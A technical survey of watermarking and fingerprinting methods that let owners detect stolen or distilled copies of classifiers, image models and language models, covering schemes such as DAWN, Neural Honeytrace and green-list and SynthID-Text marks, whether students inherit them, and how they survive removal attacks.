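### Carrying a graded signal in hard labels

Neural Honeytrace, by Xu and colleagues, requires no retraining and also works with hard labels. Its triggers combine pictures from ordinary classes, as in MEA-Defender. The owner passes them through the victim and stores the features from its last feature layer. When a customer sends a query, Neural Honeytrace compares the query's features with the stored ones and calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then mixes the victim's scores with those of a real picture from the target class:

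mixed scores = (1 − sᵅ) × original scores + sᵅ × reference scores

Because α is above 1, the change is small unless the query strongly resembles the triggers. A surrogate that learns to associate this resemblance with the target class can output that class for a full trigger, even though the thief never sent one.

A single hard label can't show a slight increase in probability, so Neural Honeytrace spreads the signal over many queries. For a query with similarity s, it returns the target class in place of the original answer with probability sᵝ, where β is above 1. If β is 3 (an invented value), a query with similarity 0.9 gets the target class 73 percent of the time, and a query with similarity 0.5 gets it 12.5 percent of the time. The surrogate can learn this pattern from thousands of labels.

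Xu and colleagues tested the design against a thief who used public photographs. For comparison, the table includes the accuracy of surrogate models extracted from victim models marked with EWE.

| Data | Thief sees | Triggers that work in surrogate (%) | Surrogate's accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy with EWE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | soft labels | 65.00 | 83.23 | 88.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | hard labels | 47.80 | 81.60 | 82.84 |
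| CIFAR-100 | soft labels | 52.40 | 46.97 | 66.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | hard labels | 76.40 | 45.46 | 56.70 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | soft labels | 52.80 | 42.61 | 73.33 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | hard labels | 46.40 | 36.49 | 49.62 |

The mark survived with both kinds of label. But on the two harder datasets, the altered answers also made the surrogates much worse, so Neural Honeytrace is partly a way to degrade the copy. The victim lost far less accuracy. On the bird dataset, it was 80.13 percent accurate with Neural Honeytrace and about 82.5 percent with each of three other watermarks.

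The difference probably arises because the thief's photographs came from other collections. Neural Honeytrace reduces the similarity score when the victim model's confidence in its answer is at least 95 percent, so customers who send the kind of pictures the model was built for get fewer altered answers. Customers with unusual pictures may get more altered answers than the model's test accuracy suggests. The rule also helps a thief with in-distribution data. When the thief queried the CIFAR-10 model with its own training pictures, the share of triggers that worked fell to 29.20 percent with soft labels and 22.20 percent with hard labels. An owner could still prove copying at either rate with enough queries.

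### Models that return images or embeddings

An image can carry a watermark that people can't see. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to protect models that remove rain from photographs or ribs from chest X-rays. A second network hides the same small picture, such as a logo, in every image the model returns. A surrogate that imitates these images closely has to reproduce the hidden picture too, and a third network, the extractor, recovers it from the surrogate's images.

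At first the extractor mostly failed on surrogates, because their images contain noise that was absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a surrogate of their own and trained the extractor on its images too. They then tested the extractor on surrogates with four architectures and several loss functions. For rain removal, it recovered the watermark from at least 99 percent of images in every test.

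In most of the X-ray tests, it recovered the mark from every image, but the rate was 93 percent with a plain convolutional network and 71 percent with one combination of losses. Without the practice surrogate, it recovered the mark from no images in seven of the nine X-ray tests, and from 44 percent in the best one. An image counted as a success only if the recovered picture closely matched the original.

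Other designs hide a string of bits instead. Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, train an image generator to put the owner's message into every picture. With a 100-bit message, at least 74 bits must match to keep the risk of a false match from one picture below one in a million. If a surrogate's pictures reproduced 90 percent of the bits correctly, the owner would miss the mark in about one picture in a million. The owner can read the message from pictures that the suspect model's users have posted online, without querying the model.

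Some APIs return an embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder produces. EmbMarker, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, watermarks text embeddings. The owner chooses a set of moderately common words and a secret target embedding. The more of these words a customer's text contains, the further the API shifts the text's embedding towards the target. To test a suspect encoder, the owner checks whether it places texts full of these words closer to the target than texts without them. WARDEN, a 2024 successor, uses several targets to make the watermark harder to remove.

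TwinMark can also mark embeddings, although Karim and colleagues tested it on image models and again trained the mark into the victim model. It stores each bit in the embeddings' second moment, the average product of each pair of coordinates, including each coordinate paired with itself. Suppose two embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first coordinate averages 0, but its square averages 0.64, while the second coordinate's square averages 0.36. An owner could read the bit as 1 if the first coordinate's square has the larger average and as 0 if the second's does. The real design uses secret combinations of many coordinates.

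Karim and colleagues detected this mark in all ten students trained to imitate the embeddings, with 3.4 percent of bits wrong. But they couldn't find it in students trained on the class probabilities, and students trained on embeddings didn't carry it in the class scores. An owner who sells both kinds of output therefore needs a mark in each. A thief could also defeat the embedding mark by rotating all the embeddings, which leaves the distances between them unchanged.

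### What the owner has to choose

The classifier designs differ in what they cost honest customers and what the owner can learn from a match.

| Design | Effect on honest customers | Retraining | Works with hard labels | Identifies the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | a few completely wrong answers | no | yes | yes |
| DynaMarks | shifted probabilities, same class | no | no | no |
| CosWM | shifted probabilities, up to about 1 percent less accuracy | yes | no | no |
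| TwinMark | shifted probabilities, 1.3 points less accuracy | yes | not tested | no |
| Neural Honeytrace | shifted probabilities and some wrong answers | no | yes | no |

An owner who can't accept any deliberate errors might prefer DynaMarks, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Customers who use only that class would notice nothing, but the changed confidence scores can cause problems for others. Suppose a hospital sends every scan to a doctor unless the model is at least 90 percent sure. DynaMarks would push many confident answers below that threshold, so doctors would have to check far more scans.

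DAWN's ability to identify the account is a strong reason to accept its errors. The other classifier watermarks can show that somebody copied the model, but the owner must then find out who made the queries. DAWN links the copy to a particular customer, whose contract may forbid extraction, although a thief can still use a false name or buy access through a reseller.

DAWN works best against thieves who send many queries. A thief who needs only 3,000 queries would collect about 15 triggers if DAWN answers 0.5 percent of queries wrongly. If the owner already suspects that account, 15 may be enough, because an independent ten-class model would match more than half of them only about once in 30,000 tests. But if the owner tests a million customers' trigger sets of this size, an independent model would match more than half the triggers in about 34 sets by chance. To plant 109 triggers in 3,000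 queries, the owner would have to answer 3.6 percent of the queries wrongly, which few honest customers would tolerate.

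## Marking a language model's text so that models trained on it inherit the mark

A language model's API returns text rather than class labels or probabilities, so the model's owner has to put the mark in the text. The model chooses hundreds of tokens for each answer, and often several tokens would work equally well in the same place. The owner can let a secret key influence these choices, usually without readers noticing.

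### Green lists and tournaments

In the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a hash of the secret key and the preceding tokens determines which tokens are green. The owner adds a fixed amount, δ, to each green token's logit before converting the logits to probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the model considers only four next tokens, with these invented probabilities: "hot" at 50 percent, "good" at 30, "thin" at 15 and "salty" at 5. The key makes "good" and "salty" green. If δ is 1.27, each green token becomes about 3.6 times as likely relative to the others. "Good" rises to 56 percent and "salty" to 9 percent, so the chance of a green token goes from 35 to 66 percent. The mark has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token. For example, a green token's probability would rise only from 0.1 percent to about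 0.4 percent.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind uses in its Gemini chatbot, instead chooses each token through a tournament. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the hash sets up m functions, each assigning a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The system draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The first function decides the first round, the second function the second, and so on until one token remains.

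With m = 2, the four draws might be "hot", "good", "hot" and "thin". If the first function gives "hot" a 0 and the others a 1, "good" and "thin" win their pairs. If the second function then gives "good" a 1 and "thin" a 0, the model writes "good". Winners tend to have more 1s than expected by chance, so the owner checks for the mark by averaging these values over a long text.

Unlike the green list, SynthID-Text is distortion-free, at least for single tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, it leaves each token's probability unchanged. Another distortion-free method, Gumbel-max, gives each token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. A likely token can be picked with a moderate R, while an unlikely one needs an R very close to 1.

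### How a student picks up the mark

Researchers call marked text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it. Sablayrolles and colleagues coined the term in 2020 for altered images. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a language model can learn to produce watermarked text. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens each, then trained an unmarked copy of the model on them. The copy's text carried the mark even though no watermarking algorithm adjusted its token choices during generation.

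Models learned stronger watermarks, which distort the text more, more easily. With these watermarks, the median p-value for a 200-token passage was below 0.0001. Watermarks that distorted the text less needed more training examples and were fainter in the trained model's output. Gu and colleagues wanted to watermark models with public weights rather than catch model thieves. They also warn that the same training lets someone forge a rival's watermark.

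Sander and colleagues used this effect to test for unauthorised training. Their teacher model generated 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, using a green list that depended on the two preceding tokens. They then trained Llama-7B students on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With access to a student's weights, they could detect the mark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5 percent of the training text was marked.

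The trace appears only after token sequences that were in the student's training data. The hash gives every sequence its own green list, so learning that "good" is green after "soup was" doesn't help predict which tokens are green after "tea was". The ordinary watermark detector therefore works poorly on arbitrary text from the student. Sander and colleagues instead gave the student text similar to the marked text, so that the same sequences would recur, and scored up to millions of tokens.

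Detection is much easier if the owner has kept all the text sent to a group of accounts, because some of it will be the text the thief used. In the test with 5 percent marked data, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the thief had used 0.1 percent of the logged text, but below 10⁻³⁰ when the thief had used 10 percent. An owner who can link a suspect to particular accounts can therefore get much stronger evidence from the same student.

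### How many preceding tokens the key uses

The owner has to decide how many preceding tokens go into the hash. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by having a teacher model, GLM-4-9b-chat, write 200,000 marked question-answer pairs and training a student model, Llama-7b, on them three times. They then gave the student openings from ordinary web text and tested what it wrote, in samples of a million tokens. Their window size n includes the token being chosen, so at n = 1 the same tokens are green everywhere.

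| Window size n | Preceding tokens in the hash | Median p-value, green list | Median p-value, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| 2 | 1 | about 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | about 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| 3 | 2 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With the smallest windows, the owner needs very little text to detect the mark. At n = 1, a thousand tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸ for the green list. At n = 2, ten thousand tokens gave about the same p-value for the green list and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for SynthID-Text. At n = 4, even a million tokens gave no evidence of either watermark.

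The main reason is that the student has more separate preferences to learn as n grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there is one green list at n = 1, 50,000 at n = 2, 2.5 billion at n = 3 and 125 trillion at n = 4. Most of these lists would never come up in 200,000 answers, and many of the rest would come up only once or twice. As n grows, the student's own text also contains more sequences that were absent from its training data, where it has learned no preference.

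Pan and colleagues confirmed this by sorting prefixes (the preceding tokens that go into the hash) by their frequency in the training data. The more common a prefix, the more strongly the student favoured the marked tokens after it. After prefixes that made up less than about one in 20,000 of the total, the student behaved almost like a model trained on unmarked text. Most of the evidence at n = 2 and n = 3 therefore comes from common words and phrases.

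A short window also has disadvantages. Gu and colleagues note that it tends to make marked text more repetitive. A thief can also discover a green list that never changes by counting which words the teacher overuses, whereas a long window spreads the pattern too thinly to find. A student learns the mark from the same regularities that a thief would use to remove it.

SynthID-Text was already undetectable at n = 3, where the green list still gave strong evidence. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that student models learn low-distortion marks less readily. An owner who wants to preserve the text's quality may have to accept a weaker trace in copies of the model.

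### Students with several teachers

A thief may collect answers from several companies, each with its own watermark. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from each of two teachers with opposite green lists, so that each token favoured by one was disfavoured by the other. The student learned both sets of preferences, which cancelled out, and tests for the two marks gave p-values of 0.28 and 0.72, compared with about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ after training on one teacher alone.

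Two companies would hardly ever pick opposite keys by accident. When one teacher used a green list and the other used SynthID-Text, both marks remained detectable but became much weaker. The p-value for the green list rose from about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Part of the loss was presumably due to each teacher supplying only half the training data, rather than to any clash between the marks. An owner could probably make up for the loss by testing more text.

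Adding more teachers is a bigger problem for owners. Pan and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training data among a growing number of teachers with random keys. Detection became steadily harder, while the student performed about as well as before. A thief who mixes sources for variety may therefore escape detection without trying to remove the watermark. However, collecting from many companies means opening more accounts and increases the chance that one of the companies will notice.

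### Marking the tokens a student is likely to absorb

A green-list watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that have little effect on what the student learns. In antidistillation fingerprinting, Xu and colleagues choose the increases by estimating how a student would respond to training on each token. They adapted the idea from antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's answers to make them less useful for training.

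The owner doesn't know which student the thief will use, so the method relies on a proxy, a small model that stands in for it. At each step, the teacher's key produces a green list S as before. The proxy reads the same text and gives each possible next token t a probability, q_t. Adding up these probabilities for the green tokens gives L, the chance that the proxy would choose a green token. Each token then gets the score

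Δ_t = q_t (1[t ∈ S] − L)

where 1[t ∈ S] is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is not. The teacher adds λ × Δ_t to the token's logit, and λ sets the strength of the mark. Green tokens have positive scores and the others have negative ones. In both groups, the scores are largest for tokens that the proxy considers likely.

The formula comes from a question about training: if the proxy trained on token t, how much would its chance of choosing a green token rise? For a small training step, the answer is proportional to

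⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩

The first gradient is the direction in which training on t moves the proxy's weights, and the second is the direction that increases L fastest. Their inner product is large when the directions align. Calculating it separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that training can move each logit independently and equally easily. The product then reduces to the score above, minus a constant that is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the choice.

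This assumption holds exactly if only the proxy's final layer can change. Real students usually change in many layers, so the score is an approximation for them.

The soup example shows how the method differs from a green list. For simplicity, let the proxy and the teacher give the four tokens the same probabilities. The green tokens are "good" and "salty", so L = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The score for "good" is 0.30 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.195, and the score for "hot" is 0.50 × (0 − 0.35) = −0.175. With λ = 4, the teacher's probabilities change as follows:

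| Token | Green? | Probability before (%) | Score Δ | With a green list, δ = 1.27 (%) | With antidistillation fingerprinting, λ = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | no | 50 | −0.175 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| good | yes | 30 | 0.195 | 56.3 | 60.5 |
| thin | no | 15 | −0.0525 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| salty | yes | 5 | 0.0325 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

Both methods raise the chance of a green token from 35 to about 66 percent. The green list nearly doubles the chance of the odd choice, "salty". Antidistillation fingerprinting hardly changes that chance, and almost all of its increase goes to "good".

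Favouring "good" also affects the student more. If training raises the proxy's logit for "good" by 0.1, the proxy becomes about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a green token. The same increase for "salty" adds only about 0.3 points, because the proxy is unlikely to choose "salty".

Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). The hash used the two preceding tokens and made half the vocabulary green. For mathematics and conversation, the teacher was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different company. For programming, the teacher, the proxy and one of the students were versions of Qwen built for writing code.

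They varied the strength of both marks and compared the evidence at equal quality. Quality was the share of problems the teacher solved in mathematics, the share of programs that passed their tests in programming, and the naturalness of the answers, measured with the unmarked teacher, in conversation. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave stronger evidence than the green list on all three, including when the student and the proxy were different models. At one level of teacher accuracy on GSM8K, its p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green list.

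Neither figure would meet a standard of 1 in 1,000, but the owner can test more text. Under the p-value formula that Xu and colleagues use, and assuming that the student's preference for green tokens stays the same, antidistillation fingerprinting would reach 0.001 with 1.5 times as many tokens, while the green list would need 2.9 times as many. At this accuracy, antidistillation fingerprinting would therefore need roughly half as much text as the green list.

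Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers sent to suspicious accounts, so a student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. They tested such mixtures using strong marks, which lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 52 percent with antidistillation fingerprinting and 47 percent with a green list. No company would want to send such answers to ordinary customers. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave stronger evidence than the green list for most mixtures, but both gave weak evidence when only a small share of the text was marked. The owner also has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every marked answer.

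### What the mark does to the text

Accuracy on test questions may not reveal how much a watermark harms the writing. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gloaguen and colleagues' evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had learned a strong green-list mark (δ = 4) that appears when it writes in French. On French benchmark tasks, its accuracy fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

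Hwang and colleagues then gave it 500 creative writing prompts in French. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The average score given by a language model acting as judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. Hwang and colleagues also found that the figure reported as perplexity in the earlier evaluation was the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, which had risen only from 2.15 to 3.08. With δ reduced to 2, perplexity still more than doubled, and at δ = 1 the mark was too weak to detect reliably.

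This criticism concerns marks that an owner trains into a model before releasing its weights, to recognise the model later behind somebody else's API. It doesn't directly concern marks that a thief's student model picks up from an API's answers. But Xu and colleagues also judge mathematics by accuracy and programming by whether the code works, and both measures could miss clumsy writing. Their measure for conversation is closer to perplexity, and antidistillation fingerprinting also beat the green list on it. The fingerprinting therefore does less harm than a green list of the same strength, though customers might still notice the difference from unmarked text.

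As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues raise the logits of only those green tokens that are already close to the highest logit. In the soup example, the logit for "good" is 0.5 below that for "hot", while the logit for "salty" is 2.3 below it. With a limit of 1, only "good" would get the increase. This leaves fewer marked tokens in each answer, but an owner testing a whole model can combine a thousand answers.

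With two settings of the limit, the mark raised perplexity by only 2 and 4 percent over the unmarked model. An equally strong mark spread over randomly chosen green tokens raised it by 11 and 25 percent. Like Xu and colleagues, they got better results by concentrating the mark on plausible tokens. But they trained the mark into the model deliberately, so a thief's student might not learn the sparser mark as well.

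In *ModelShield*, Pang, Qi and colleagues (2024) let the model choose the watermark words. The API adds an instruction to each customer's query telling the model to include some special words in its answer as watermarks. The method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so even a company that resells another company's model could use it. They marked ChatGPT's answers this way and used them to train student models based on GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. They report detecting the mark even in students trained on the answers to only 400 queries.

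To test a suspect, the owner searches its answers for the words ChatGPT chose, takes the 1 percent of answers with the highest scores, and treats a p-value below 0.05 as proof of copying, which is a lenient standard. The choice of words also depends on ChatGPT's own tendencies rather than a secret key, so an independent model might tend to use the same ones.

In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) object to inherited watermarks in general because the owner must add them before the theft and they may make the model worse. They instead look for answers to which the suspected teacher assigns a higher probability than comparable models do, since a student tends to favor the same answers as its teacher. This can work even if the model was unmarked when it was copied. But it lacks the guarantee that a random secret key provides, because two independent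 models trained on similar data can also favor similar answers.

### Marks in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers value these reasoning traces as training data, and the traces are long, so a watermark can cover many more tokens. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model trained on watermarked traces inherits the mark. TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that switches randomly between two secret keys, because with a single key the model would always give the same answer to the same question.

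A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher generated traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, and filtering for correct and well-formed solutions left about 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark. Training on these traces raised the GSM8K score of the student, Qwen2.5-3B, from 64.5 percent to 79.9 with TextSeal, 78.8 with Gumbel-max and 75.2 with SynthID-Text, compared with 75.5 for unmarked traces. The marks therefore did not protect the teacher's abilities from being copied, and were useful to the owner only as evidence.

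All three marks were clearly detectable in the student, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, even though the hash used three preceding tokens, a length at which Pan and colleagues had found nothing. The difference is probably mostly due to the test. The TextSeal experiment used the student's weights and the traces it had trained on, so every scored position repeated a sequence the student had seen. Pan and colleagues had only text that the student wrote on other subjects. A student can therefore inherit a mark that an owner with ordinary API access would have little chance of finding.

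*Watermark Basins* narrows this gap with a test that needs only the suspect's text. The owner calculates how training on that text would change the weights of a small unmarked model, then does the same with fresh text from the teacher, marked with the real key, and with text marked with each of 999 decoy keys. These changes mostly reflect the subject and style of the answers, so the owner removes the directions of change that text from unmarked models also commonly produces. If the suspect learned from the teacher, what remains of its change should point in a similar direction to the change for the real key.

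This test does not depend on the same short sequences recurring. For each window length, the researchers compared it with counting favoured tokens, using 1,200 student models built from 24 different models and each trained on about 1,900 marked traces. The window here includes only the preceding tokens.

| Preceding tokens in the hash | Students detected by counting tokens (%) | Students detected by comparing weight changes (%) |
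|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 79 |
| 2 | 12 | 66 |
| 3 | 1 | 45 |

Both tests used about a million tokens from each student and a false-positive risk of 1 in 1,000. Counting tokens did far worse than in Pan and colleagues' experiment, even with one preceding token. Their student had trained on about a hundred times as many answers, which gave it many more chances to learn each preference.

The new test mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics. Students based on one Qwen model solved about 91 percent of GSM8K problems, and with three preceding tokens the test caught 90 percent of these students. Students based on a tiny model solved only about 1 percent of the problems, and the test caught 4 percent of these students. An owner has little reason to pursue a useless copy, so the overall figures understate how well the test works on copies worth pursuing. However, the test caught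 only 24 percent of students based on Qwen3-8B-Base, even though they solved 87 percent of the problems.

A thief might weaken the mark by lowering the model's temperature, which makes it choose the most likely token more often and leaves fewer choices for the watermark to influence. With three preceding tokens and an accepted risk of 1 in 100, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the new test's detection rate from 99 to 51 percent, and the rate for counting tokens fell from 9 to 2 percent. Mixing marked traces with unmarked ones works even better. The new test caught more than nine in ten students when 75 percent of the traces were marked, but did no better than chance when 10 percent or fewer were.

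The new test also misses most copies when its questions cover the wrong subject. At the same accepted risk, it detected at most 5 percent of students that had learned only mathematics when the questions were about programming.

Researchers disagree about whether to mark a model's reasoning. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) marks only the final answer, because ordinary watermarks can disrupt the model's logic. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which aims to protect models with public weights, marks the reasoning because there are many acceptable ways to reason but often only one right answer. For detecting models trained on the output, the second argument seems stronger, since the reasoning contains most of the training text and most of the places where the model could have written something else.

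But many providers now hide the traces from customers. A thief can ask another model to expand the visible answers and short summaries into new traces. *Watermark Basins* reports that these new traces can recover much of the benefit of the originals. Most of the training text would then come from the other model and would not carry the teacher's mark, so an owner would want to mark the visible answers too.

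A thief might also use the teacher only as a grader, letting the student write its own answers and training it on the scores. No text passes from teacher to student, so a watermark in the teacher's text cannot reach the student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hides the mark in the scores, by favouring certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. Students trained on these scores used the favoured forms and methods more, including on questions outside the training data.

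### Watermarks already in use

Some companies already mark their models' text for reasons other than detecting models trained on it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The law requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and several other large developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic. The answers a thief collects from these companies' models to train another model will therefore be watermarked.

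These marks were designed to identify text, which makes them less suitable for identifying copied models. Anthropic says Claude's choice of word depends on the key and "a few words that come before". If that means three or more tokens, Pan and colleagues' results suggest that counting tokens in a student's writing would not detect the mark, though comparing weight changes might. The mark is also sparser in code, where a wrong token can break the program, so a student trained mainly on Claude's programming answers would have less of it to learn.

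Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, so even if a student model inherited it strongly, Anthropic would still need account records to find out who had collected the text.

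## Testing whether a watermark survives

An owner can find out whether a watermark survives by stealing the marked model before anyone else does. The owner extracts practice surrogates, attacks them as a thief might, and runs the ownership test on what is left. A full test has eight steps:

1. Write down the thief's data, query budget and knowledge.
2. Train surrogates with several architectures, with hard and soft labels, and on different query data.
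3. Check that each surrogate is accurate enough to be worth stealing.
4. Run the same ownership test on independent models.
5. Prune the surrogates, fine-tune them, and extract second copies from them.
6. Try removal attacks designed for this kind of watermark.
7. Repeat the whole test with several random seeds.
8. Report accuracy and removal cost beside every survival figure.

### Describing the thief

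*NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermarking service for models that produce images, and describes the assumed thief in unusual detail. The thief can send unlimited queries through the API, and knows the watermarking method and how owners draw their keys, but not the key itself. The thief also never sees the result of an ownership test. This matters because a thief who could run the test could keep altering the surrogate until the test no longer detected the watermark.

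Whether EWE's watermark survives can depend on one secret, the pair of classes it links. Jia and colleagues gave a thief every other detail of EWE, including the trigger. When the thief guessed the wrong pair, the mark's success rate in Fashion MNIST surrogates fell from 48.81 to 22.82 percent, but an owner could still detect the mark with about 30 queries. Guessing the right pair reduced the rate to 6.34 percent. Jia and colleagues argue that trying all 90 possible pairs would take too much computing to be worthwhile, but this is less convincing for small networks, which train quickly.

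The amount of data a thief needs also varies. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic study of eleven watermarks for image classifiers, measured how many unlabelled images it takes to extract a good copy. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained from scratch needed about 20,000, while one that started from a network pretrained on other images needed about 5,000. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, both needed at least 500,000.

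### Making the surrogates

A watermark's survival can also depend on whether the surrogate starts from a pretrained network. Lukas and colleagues found that EWE survived in surrogates trained from scratch but not in pretrained ones. Starting from a pretrained network also reduced the thief's computing to about 40 percent of a full training run on CIFAR-10 and 25 percent on ImageNet. An owner who tests only surrogates trained from scratch would therefore miss that a thief could remove the watermark while using less computing.

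Lukas and colleagues also warn that a watermark that survives when the stolen copy has the victim's architecture may not survive when the thief uses a different one. Xiao and colleagues tested the crafted-class watermark on pairs of victims and surrogates from three architectures, and its survival hardly changed.

The test should vary the labels and queries as well. Hard labels reduced T2S's survival on CIFAR-100 by 27 points, and Neural Honeytrace's success rate fell by more than half when the thief queried with the victim's own training pictures. The task also affects survival. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, EWE's success rate in surrogates was 99.65 percent on CIFAR-10 but 60.16 percent on the larger photographs of Imagenette, so an owner should run the test on the model they intend to sell.

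### Checking the copies and the controls

Lukas and colleagues consider a surrogate well trained if its accuracy is within five percentage points of the victim's. The ComMark surrogate that recognised only 4.69 percent of traffic signs fails this check, but so do some more useful copies. Xiao and colleagues report 81.33 percent watermark survival in a surrogate for CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad classes. That surrogate was almost ten points less accurate than its victim. Some buyers might still accept it at a low price, so the owner should report such copies separately instead of leaving them out.

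The owner also needs independent models as controls. Lukas and colleagues tested 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. To keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent for EWE on ImageNet, they had to set the threshold at 16.38 percent of triggers matched, although random guessing among a thousand classes would match only 0.1 percent.

Controls should go through the same treatment as the surrogates. Xiao and colleagues extracted a copy of an unmarked CIFAR-10 model. The copy put 11.33 percent of the crafted pictures in the two classes they count as matches, compared with 12.00 percent for the unmarked model, so extraction alone does not produce the matches.

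Good controls are especially important for NWaaS, which leaves the protected model unchanged and trains a separate decoder to read the owner's mark from the model's images. A surrogate presumably passes the test because its images resemble the protected model's, so the owner has to show that an equally good independent model fails.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and second extraction

Xiao and colleagues argue that testing only whether a watermark survives extraction is too weak, because a thief who has extracted a surrogate has its weights and can modify it. A watermark that reappears in the surrogate is useless if the thief can remove it before offering the surrogate to customers.

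Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights or neurons to zero, did little to remove the EWE watermark. Jia and colleagues got the watermark's success rate in the surrogate below 20 percent only by pruning so heavily that accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Pruning damages both the watermark and the model's accuracy because the watermark and the task share neurons.

Training the surrogate further after pruning worked better for the thief. It reduced the watermark's success rate to around 20 percent with little loss of accuracy, even with half the neurons removed. The owner could still detect a watermark of that strength with about 100 queries. However, the thief in this test retrained on the watermarked victim model's answers, which carry traces of the watermark. Retraining on labels from another source might have weakened it more.

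Szyller and colleagues tested whether the watermark from DAWN, which plants wrong answers in an API's responses, survives fine-tuning and a second extraction, in which the thief trains a new surrogate on the first one's answers to fresh inputs. The thief had only a few natural pictures and generated the rest in three of the six experiments, and could use any number of public photographs in the other three. The table gives the victim's accuracy, the first surrogate's accuracy, and the results after each attack.

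| Task and thief's data | Victim (%) | First surrogate (%) | After second extraction: accuracy, mark (%) | After fine-tuning: accuracy, mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, few pictures | 98.7 | 71.1 | 49.1, 11.1 | 63.7, 22.2 |
| Traffic signs, few pictures | 91.5 | 50.7 | 29.5, 3.4 | 42.1, 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, few pictures | 84.5 | 45.7 | 37.8, 3.0 | 38.4, 4.1 |
| Traffic signs, unlimited pictures | 98.4 | 97.7 | 97.3, 17.6 | 97.2, 7.8 |
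| CIFAR-10, unlimited pictures | 94.7 | 88.4 | 84.9, 11.9 | 84.9, 16.8 |
| Caltech-256 objects, unlimited pictures | 74.6 | 72.0 | 71.0, 9.7 | 70.8, 22.6 |

Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN defeats both attacks when the thief has little data. But the mark fell below DAWN's threshold of half the triggers in all six cases. In the first three, the copy's poor accuracy, 35 to 62 points below the victim's, protected the owner instead. Most of that gap existed before the thief tried to remove the mark, and fine-tuning widened it by only 7 to 9 points.

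When the thief had unlimited pictures, removing the watermark lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The thief needed another 100,000 photographs but no more paid queries, because the surrogate labelled them. DAWN is therefore better suited to fields such as medical imaging, where thieves can't easily collect suitable pictures.

Some of these removals may be incomplete. The fine-tuned Caltech-256 surrogate still gave 22.6 percent of the chosen wrong answers, compared with 0.4 percent for guessing among 256 classes. Pruning half the weights of a traffic-sign surrogate reduced its match rate from 72.54 to 33.34 percent and its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Guessing among the 43 signs would match about 2 percent. DAWN's rule misses both copies, but a lower threshold might detect them. An independent model might also give some of these wrong answers, since DAWN chooses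 them from classes to which the victim model assigns high probability. The removal tests include no independent models for comparison.

A thief can also leave the mark in place and refuse to answer the owner's test queries. Jia and colleagues tried two standard detectors of unusual inputs, which caught 99.93 and 92.82 percent of EWE's triggers. The detectors also blocked enough ordinary queries to reduce the surrogate's accuracy by 7.00 and 8.64 points. Crafted-class pictures were harder to detect, with the best detector scoring 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

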